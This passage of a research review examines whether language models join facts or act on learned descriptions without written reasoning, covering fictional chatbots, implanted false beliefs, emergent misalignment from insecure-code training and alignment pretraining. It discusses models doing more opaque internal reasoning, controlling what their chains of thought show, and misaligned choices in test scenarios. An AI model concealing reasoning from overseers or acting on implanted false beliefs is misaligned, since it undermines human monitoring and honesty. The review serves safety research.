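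The example about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize belongs to the hard type. Of the 7,232 questions, 4,484 ask who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a particular person was born. The bridge is a year in 96% of the dataset, so an average over all the questions mostly measures how well models handle years. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the 80% figure comes from a small sample.

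The difference may arise because models recall a university's country almost automatically from its name, whereas a birth year is one of many details they know about a person. The researchers looked inside the networks and found that a representation of the bridge entity formed more often on the types of question that models answered well. This finding fits the explanation but does not establish it.

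### Invented facts

Even a careful search of public text cannot rule out that the combined fact appeared in a model's training data. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on invented facts. They wrote 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a fictional city. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, both with a direct answer and with written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, in 30 wordings each, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

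The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The two open models were instruction-tuned and the two OpenAI models were chat models, so the experiment compares answering with and without written reasoning, not stages of training. All four learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered directly. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city linked to someone else in the test.

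The researchers then tried to remove the obstacles inside Llama. To put the facts in a usable order, they trained the first fact of each chain into the lower layers only and the second into higher layers. Accuracy on direct answers stayed near chance, but the staged training also weakened recall of the single facts, so this was an imperfect test of the ordering account. They also tried adding a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 of 32, just after it had processed the description, but this failed too.

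The models succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say directly who created Kevin's favourite language. During pretraining it had learned who created Python, presumably from thousands of documents, and it may have stored that fact in more places or in a more flexible form than anything it learned in fine-tuning. The failure with two invented facts is therefore weak evidence about facts that a model has known since pretraining.

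The models also answered two-hop questions directly when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as a success at direct two-hop reasoning, but a document that mentions both Russ and Showing could teach a model to link the two without going through Hay. SOCRATES was built to exclude this kind of shortcut. The models also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, but then the facts did not have to come from the weights.

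The training data included written solutions for 450 chains. The models learned from these to solve new chains in writing, but their direct answers did not improve, which may be the most useful finding for post-training. Karmim and colleagues later saw a similar failure in small models unless the pretraining data included the combined facts. Both studies used only supervised training.

### Higher scores by January 2026

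Newer models do much better on facts they learned in pretraining. A January 2026 test linked facts that hardly anyone would have had reason to write about together. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, and another was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer to a given type of question would be right less than 5% of the time, and models got credit only if they gave the answer immediately.

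The table shows accuracy in percent with and without filler tokens (here, the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 (2023) scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions with its best-performing prompt. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

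Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on direct answers, even though Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Nearly all its errors on direct answers therefore came from failing to combine the facts. The GPT-4 results don't include the same check, and GPT-4 may have lacked some of the facts.

In other tests from January, the prompt contained tables with all the facts, and repeated the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question without written reasoning, and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. It could follow a chain of links within one forward pass, but had trouble recalling one fact from its weights and then using it to recall another.

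Recalling two facts side by side is also much easier for models than recalling them in sequence. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 always gave the right sum when asked to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The facts in the two sets differed slightly, but not by enough to explain the drop. In the sums, neither fact depends on the other, so a network can look both up at the same time. It can look up the element's name only after it has computed the sum.

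Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn its reasoning off. The test started the answer for the model, included 20 worked examples to discourage reasoning, and counted a response as wrong if it came with any reasoning. Some hidden reasoning could still have gone unreported, but this is unlikely because responses were limited to 20 tokens and the model failed on four-hop questions, which are easy with written reasoning.

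### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens contain neither the facts nor the bridge entity, and the model doesn't write them, so an answer given after filler still counts as direct. Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless text could improve recall of single facts. The effect was larger on two-hop questions, where filler nearly doubled Opus 4's score. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

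It is not obvious why. The extra tokens give the network more computation, but the filler text is fixed in advance, and within a forward pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model finds the bridge entity in layer 20 while processing one token, the lower layers cannot use that result at the next token. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, such as several attempts at the same lookup, but adds no sequential steps. Writing "1989" does add sequential steps, because the top layer's result becomes input to the bottom layer at the next token.

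Gemini's scores may reflect both kinds of limit. If each additional hop succeeded as often as the first join did, three-hop accuracy would be about 21% without filler (0.46²) and 36% with it (0.60²). The actual scores were close, at 18% and 34%. By the same calculation, four-hop accuracy with filler would be about 22% (0.60³), but Gemini scored near chance, perhaps because a fourth hop does not fit into the available layers. The comparison is rough, since the longer questions also use different kinds of facts.

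### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Subramani compared its direct answers with those of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, many of them newly written multi-hop questions. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer as the first token. Each model answered each prompt 20 or 50 times, 540 answers in all, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

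Four of the prompts are versions of one question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. In the longest version, the chain leading to the inventor runs from Albert Einstein's birthplace to the longest river through it, then to the last capital downstream on that river, and then to the inventor that capital's airport is named after. The shorter versions start further along this chain.

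| Where the question starts | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |

Astra did worse as the chain got longer, which suggests that it was working through the steps. If it had memorized the final answer, the starting point should have mattered less. On another pair of questions about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of a grain, Astra was always right and Sol was almost never right. Both models failed completely at decoding a short message in cipher. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

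The design is informal, as Subramani acknowledges. One person chose the prompts, and the published table shows the ones that person found most instructive. The four questions above share an ending, so they are closer to one item than to four. They may also allow shortcuts. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might identify the right person from that fact without using the clue about the river. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model could guess from a handful of likely elements. Sampling the same prompt 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, but not how many other questions it could answer. Still, guessing can hardly explain scores of 70% or 100%, and the difference between the two models is too consistent to be noise.

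Broader tests also found a large jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate number. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the card, measured time horizons on competition mathematics. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

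*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of 37 tests and estimated a horizon of 8 minutes to 1 hour ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). The upper part of this range depends on a debatable assumption. Astra did so well on ten of the tests that the usual curve no longer fitted, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours, with almost no upper bound. One critic replied that the data support only a horizon above 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes is well above the 3 minutes measured for GPT-5.5, and the same team had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

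Most of those tests have little to do with stored facts. On one, a lookup test with up to ten hops, Astra made no mistakes, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The results group this test with pattern puzzles under abstract reasoning, so the prompt may well supply the links. If so, it resembles the January experiment with tables, on which Opus 4.5 also did well. Filler tokens still raised Astra's mathematics scores by up to 12 points, so the model does not use its full capacity when it answers right after the question.

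### Did reasoning training cause the rise?

Reasoning training may not explain the high scores. All the models with high scores had it, but they also had more pretraining, more data and perhaps different architectures. Comparing Astra with Sol does not separate the effects of these factors, because both are finished products.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that with improved pretraining, models have become much smarter even when they do not reason in words. He lists this among the reasons that written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what models are doing, but he gives no measurements. Some independent support comes from Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who in 2024 observed the ability to join facts without written reasoning emerging during pretraining. A base model can therefore acquire at least some of this ability before any post-training.

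Model size alone seems to explain less. Among the models of 2024, larger ones were only slightly better at direct two-hop answers, although they gained a lot with written reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4 on direct answers, but this does not settle whether size matters. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use, so it may be a smaller network, and if it is, its lower score would suggest that size does matter. The lower score is evidence against the idea that each new round of post-training improves direct reasoning, because Opus 4.5 is stronger than Opus 4 in most other respects.

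The training data probably matter too. In January, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts. Gemini fell from 60% to 53% on the same questions, so part of its lead may come from unusually good knowledge of who won which award. Recent models were also trained on a great deal of written reasoning, much of it produced by other models. If a text works out who won the Nobel Prize in Taylor Swift's birth year, later models can memorize the combined fact. Reasoning training could therefore improve later models' direct answers without teaching any model to combine facts internally. Unusual combinations, such as a chemist's prize and an element's atomic number, are much less likely to benefit.

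### Running the same layers twice

Astra may also differ from earlier models in its architecture. According to press reports, it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that passes its input through the same 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer network but stores the weights of only 22.

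Subramani suggests that looping is especially helpful for multi-hop questions, because the network runs its early layers again and can recall facts stored there. If a model finds Lennon in layer 20 but needs a fact stored in layer 10, an ordinary network has already passed that layer, while a looped one reaches it again on the next pass. If each fact sits at one random depth and order is the only obstacle, the share of chains that a network could complete would be as follows.

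| Facts to join | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Four | 4% | 50% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, an ordinary network with twice as many layers would gain nothing, since its facts would still be in random order. Astra is apparently not much deeper than older models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored under 10% on two-hop questions, so a modest increase in depth could hardly account for chains of four or five facts, but reusing the layers might.

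The table is an idealization, and some evidence goes against it. When Balesni, Korbak and Evans put invented facts into the right order, Llama still could not join them, so order cannot be the only obstacle, at least for newly learned facts. The number of passes in Astra is also unknown, though *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four from the statement about depth. Looping in Astra also does not explain why Gemini 3 Pro, several months earlier, did so much better than GPT-4, unless Gemini is looped as well.

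Depth also sets only an upper limit on what a network can do in one pass. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to calculate this depth from a system's design before training begins. The measure excludes some post-training choices by design, so the paper recommends measuring direct performance separately. Two networks of equal depth could differ greatly in how well training has taught them to use it.

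### Where reinforcement learning could come in

The best hint that reinforcement learning contributed comes from the same system card. OpenAI reports that Astra is far better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words on request. This control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture was not responsible. It also found that this increase correlated with the increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

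That is suggestive, but it concerns a different ability. Two abilities can improve together because a model is improving in general, and OpenAI gives no two-hop scores from before and after reinforcement learning. Subramani objects that greater intelligence, OpenAI's explanation, is not a mechanism. Something specific in the layers, the data or the training has to allow the network to recall more facts in sequence.

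Reinforcement learning could in principle improve a model's ability to answer without writing out every step. A model that reasons before answering sometimes skips a step and still gets the answer right. Training rewards the correct answer whether or not the step appears in the text, so it can strengthen whatever internal computation replaced the missing step. Any pressure toward brief responses in training would add to this effect. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves them empty, which fits this explanation. But Astra's reasoning could equally be shorter because pretraining had already made it better at answering directly.

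Better recall of single facts, which Yang, Zang and colleagues achieved with reinforcement learning, would not be enough for a model to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 already knew almost every single fact in the January test and still failed to combine most of them. Ma and Hewitt's small gains on HotpotQA are not evidence about this ability, because their model could write out its reasoning.

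The failures of 2024 do not rule out a contribution from post-training either, because reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward in models that answered at chance. It would have much more to reward in a model that correctly answers 46% of two-hop questions without written reasoning. Researchers could test whether post-training improves the skill of joining facts by training such a model to answer one set of two-hop questions directly, then testing it on questions about unrelated facts.

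The tests described here don't show whether ordinary reasoning training has already had this effect, because none of them compares the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model on answers given without written reasoning. Researchers could make that comparison by putting the January questions to the released versions of Olmo 3 and limiting each answer to a few tokens.

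## Acting on facts known only from descriptions

Reversed facts and two-hop questions require the model to state an answer, while the third test requires it to do something that the training text described but never showed, such as replying in German. To pass, the model must learn the description well enough to recall it when given a new prompt, and then act on it. Post-training could help with either step, and a higher score alone does not show which.

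### Fictional chatbots

Berglund and colleagues taught base models about seven fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Of the other three, one extracts a name, one judges the sentiment of a text, and one always replies with the same sentence. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

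In the first version, the training text contained one description of each chatbot, copied 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with about 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, the model scored 17%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the biographies they trained on similarly needed varied wording.

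A score of 17% across seven very different tasks is low, since a model that performed one task perfectly and failed the other six would score 14%. In the version that required the model to connect two documents, the best score was 9%, although with one prompt the GPT-3 models replied in German most of the time.

With enough text, even the smallest models learned to describe the chatbots about as well as the largest, but they improved less at acting like the chatbots. Small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of their difficulty was with the tasks themselves. Instruction tuning might help, because it trains models to carry out tasks from descriptions, but this experiment included no instruction-tuned models.

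### Rewarding a described behaviour

Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when reinforcement learning follows the descriptions. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B, another base model, on all the descriptions, and a second copy on the same text without the ones about Pangolin. They then asked each copy, as Pangolin, for a film review. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. The reward was

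R = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and German is 1 for a response in German and 0 otherwise.

The copy that had not been trained on text about Pangolin learned to write very positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. It never reached the much larger reward for replying in German. The other copy replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

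The descriptions probably gave on-policy training some German replies to reinforce. A description only has to make the behaviour occasional, because reinforcement learning can then make it frequent. Suppose the first copy would reply in German once in a million responses and the second once in a hundred. In 10,000 responses, the first has about a 1% chance of producing any German, while the second produces about 100 German responses for training to reward.

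This reinforcement learning, however, also made the model tend to reply in German when the prompt named other chatbots. A test that used only Pangolin would have shown a large improvement in declarative generalization, even though the model had become less sensitive to the content of the descriptions. Studies of whether reinforcement learning improves this ability therefore need to test descriptions of behaviours that the training did not reward.

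### Facts that no document states

The training text in the chatbot experiments stated the fact outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) instead supplied only indirect evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chat models that had already been post-trained, and did not allow them to reason in writing during the tests.

In one task, they gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between these and known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example gave away the location. After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model named the right city 56% of the time when asked what a code name stood for. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about which food is common in City 50337, giving the right option an average probability of 57%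 even though the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries.

Another task used 19 simple functions with random names. The training examples gave only inputs and outputs, but GPT-3.5 could often write a function's definition, such as x + 14. It was much weaker at combining functions, despite practice at such combinations with other functions. It beat the baseline by 6 points when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting two functions.

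Treutlein and colleagues infer that the model works out the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling the examples and working it out when asked. With up to 200 relevant examples in its prompt, and without writing out any reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, and it did hardly better with 200 examples than with 10. The comparison is uneven because the model had far more examples in fine-tuning, but the inference seems reasonable.

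GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. The two models differ in pretraining as well as post-training, and the researchers did not test a base version of either, so the result does not show that post-training helped.

### What fine-tuning adds to the network

Wang, Engels and colleagues traced several of these results to a constant vector in experiments on Gemma 3 12B. They repeated the city and function tasks and added a task about risk. In the new task, the model learned to always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, from examples that never labelled the options as safe or risky. It then had to say whether it was cautious or risk-seeking.

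They fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA. For an input x, LoRA adds BAx to the layer's output, where A and B are small matrices that training adjusts. This addition could in principle be different for every word. The researchers computed it for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line, so that

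BAx ≈ c(x)v

Here v is one fixed direction, and c(x) is a number that sets its strength and sign. On these tasks, training v directly worked as well as LoRA or better. In the model that had learned to choose safely, the words closest to v included "cautious", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general concept of caution that many parts of the network use, so fine-tuning only has to push activity toward this concept to change both the model's choices and its description of itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* may help explain why fine-tuning pushes activity in such broad directions. In its experiments with harmful training data, models could learn to confine their misbehavior to the trained task, but misbehaving generally was a more stable and efficient solution.

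This account could also explain why GPT-3.5 could name the food of a hidden city, even though models usually fail to combine two newly learned facts. For the city task, Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the code name. If this makes "City 50337" work like "Paris" from a middle layer onward, the higher layers can look up the food as they would for Paris, so the question needs only one more step. But the match cannot be that simple, because the trained vectors were very different from the one that would turn the activity for a code name into the activity for the real name.

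The explanation has other limits. When the researchers trained all the layers instead of one, the model learned the city and function tasks but could barely answer the new questions about them. The constant direction may therefore be a better description of the cases where generalization works than of ordinary fine-tuning. The method also failed on a task in which the model had to report that a trigger in the prompt made it take risks. None of the tasks used written descriptions. A single direction applied everywhere also could not make one model answer in German as Pangolin and give calling codes as Aardvark, because each name would need its own direction.

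If the account is right, "reasoning" describes these results only loosely. The step from distances to Paris happens during training, over thousands of weight updates, and the network only uses the result when a user asks about City 50337. This still counts as out-of-context reasoning, but it differs from joining two stored facts within one forward pass, and there is little reason to expect training on one ability to improve the other.

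In experiments with five language models, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Generalization or Hallucination?*) found that the same process produces both correct and false inferences. The models learned to associate two concepts whether or not one had anything to do with the other. For example, if everyone in the training text who lives in a certain town also plays the oboe, a model might conclude that a new resident plays the oboe. A correct inference therefore does not show that the model judged whether the inference was valid. Researchers could check by adding misleading associations to a test and counting how often the model follows them.

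### Recognizing a description of oneself

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot test to see whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both post-trained models, on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

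After seeing at least one example reply in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no examples. But Pangolin was already the model's usual answer, and the test failed for the other two chatbots. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's behaviour than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three names. The evidence would be stronger if one model had switched between several names according to the behaviour it saw.

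In a second experiment, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A copy first fine-tuned on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that fine-tuning took seven. As in the reinforcement learning experiment, the descriptions seem to have made a behaviour easier to train. However, the second copy had no other fine-tuning in place of the descriptions, and the descriptions had also taught the first copy to write shorter replies, which could have affected the comparison. The first copy also called itself Axolotl increasingly rarely in the later rounds, even as it behaved more like Axolotl.

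A model can know a description without treating it as a description of itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to a man with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about himself and learns the facts, but does not act on them because he does not know he is the person described. They thought in 2023 that chat models such as ChatGPT knew much more about their own situation than base models did. They pointed out that training with human feedback rewards accurate statements a model makes about itself. A chat model may therefore do better on questions about itself because it has practised the answers, or because it has learned that facts about AI assistants apply to it. Only the second kind of learning would help it act on descriptions it has read elsewhere.

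### Narrow training in base models

Experiments with harmful training data show how much the assistant role matters. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that teaching a model to write insecure code also causes harmful behaviour unrelated to programming, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The models learn from examples of code, so this is induction rather than declarative generalization. The researchers also tested base models.

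In slides on *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report how often base models gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning with two conversation formats, one labelling the speakers "User" and "Assistant" and the other "User_1" and "User_2".

| Training code | User and Assistant | User_1 and User_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Insecure | 58.2% | 5.6% |

A base model can thus generalize broadly from narrow training without instruction tuning. The effect was about ten times as large when the format presented the code as an assistant's work, presumably because the model had already learned from pretraining what an assistant is. Researchers who fine-tune a base model with one format and an instruction-tuned model with another could easily mistake the effect of the format for an effect of post-training.

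*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment? (2026)* also suggests that pretraining shapes how models generalize. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the activity of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version on the test questions. They could use the activity from either version to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. This does not show that the two versions would generalize equally far. Testing that would require fine-tuning both on the same data in the same format.

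### False beliefs under scrutiny

Descriptions can also change what a model treats as true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume a false claim is true, then train another model on them. If the trained model then treats the claim as true across different tasks, researchers say it believes the claim.

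In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models, mainly the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 24 false claims. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The training mixed 40,000 documents about each claim with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Afterwards, the model used the baking claim when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, although neither task asked about baking temperatures.

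The model also kept these beliefs under most challenges. The researchers told it that its fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model held less firmly to claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

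Telling a model the false claim in its prompt worked nearly as well on ordinary tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* tested training a model on synthetic documents with the relevant facts also in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary document training when a user pushed back over several turns.

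Slocum and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model would catch its own false beliefs while thinking. Using Qwen3-32B and six false claims, they varied the length of the model's thinking from nothing to about 1,200 tokens and asked it to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the thinking consistently weakened the beliefs. In one response, the model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on the false figure, 450°F. It rarely changed a view it had stated early in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that current reasoning training does not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

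The model relied on the implanted claims about as much when it answered directly as when it thought first, so it did not need to write them out before using them. But Slocum and colleagues varied only how long one finished model thought. They did not give the same documents to a version of Qwen3 without reasoning training, so the experiment cannot show whether that training made the beliefs stronger or weaker.

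### Descriptions learned before post-training

Slocum and colleagues implanted the beliefs after post-training, but in ordinary development most descriptions of AI systems come before it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reproduced that order by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on the usual web text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on the usual text plus synthetic documents, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data.

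Each test question described a situation, such as designing a successor system, and asked the model to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one. Each "covered" question had thousands of matching documents, while the "new" questions had none. The table shows the percentage of the base models' choices that were misaligned.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | New questions |
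|---|---|---|
| Usual web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Usual text plus documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Usual text plus documents about good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

Base models can therefore act on descriptions of how AI systems behave, at least when they only have to choose between two options. The drop from 40% to 6% on new questions is the best evidence, because the documents about good behaviour did not cover the situations in those questions.

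All four models then went through the same supervised tuning and direct preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the usual text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good behaviour. The gap had narrowed from 36 points in the base models to 25, but the documents still reduced misaligned choices by 74%, compared with 80% before post-training.

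The documents about bad behaviour made the base model slightly more likely to choose misaligned actions, but after post-training that model chose them less often than the model trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, post-training used what the model had learned about the behaviour to steer it away from that behaviour. Researchers who measured only behaviour might conclude that the model had forgotten the documents.

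Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less durable effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link good AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. They write in one passage that the effect survives later fine-tuning, but this seems to hold only for smaller amounts.

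The starting gap of 37 points is hard to interpret. The document version was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer version on 0.19 million, and this difference could explain much of the gap. The same small Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have given higher scores to responses that resembled its own writing.

The amount of training probably also explains why the two studies had different results on persistence. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents through pretraining, roughly a thousand times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh added in a short fine-tuning stage. Tice and colleagues also found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. It is still unclear how much text a description needs to survive a full post-training run.

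### Absorbing a description and using it

Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning helps models absorb new text. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-2 recalled more from new articles if it was trained on questions first, but they tested single facts, not behaviour. Berglund and colleagues' small base models could already recall the chatbot descriptions, so better recall would not have helped them much.

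To find out whether post-training makes a model better at acting on descriptions from memory, a study has to measure three things: the share of descriptions the model can recall (r), its accuracy on tasks that require a description when that description is in the prompt (u), and its accuracy when it is not (A). If the model used recalled descriptions as well as ones in the prompt, A would be about r × u. Suppose a base model has r = 0.9, u = 0.4 and A = 0.18, and its instruction-tuned version has r = 0.9, u = 0.8 and A = 0.36. A doubles, but it is still half of r × u, so tuning would have improved the model's performance on the tasks without making it better at acting on descriptions from memory.

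None of these experiments makes that comparison across the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model. The original chatbot tests used only base models, while the tests of hidden cities and self-recognition used only post-trained ones.

Comparing versions of a model is harder if researchers fine-tune each one separately on the descriptions, because some versions may absorb them better than others. Putting the descriptions into pretraining avoids this problem, since every later version starts with the same stored text. Tice and colleagues did this, and their post-training did not strengthen the effect of the documents about good behaviour. However, the base model already chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning for reasoning.
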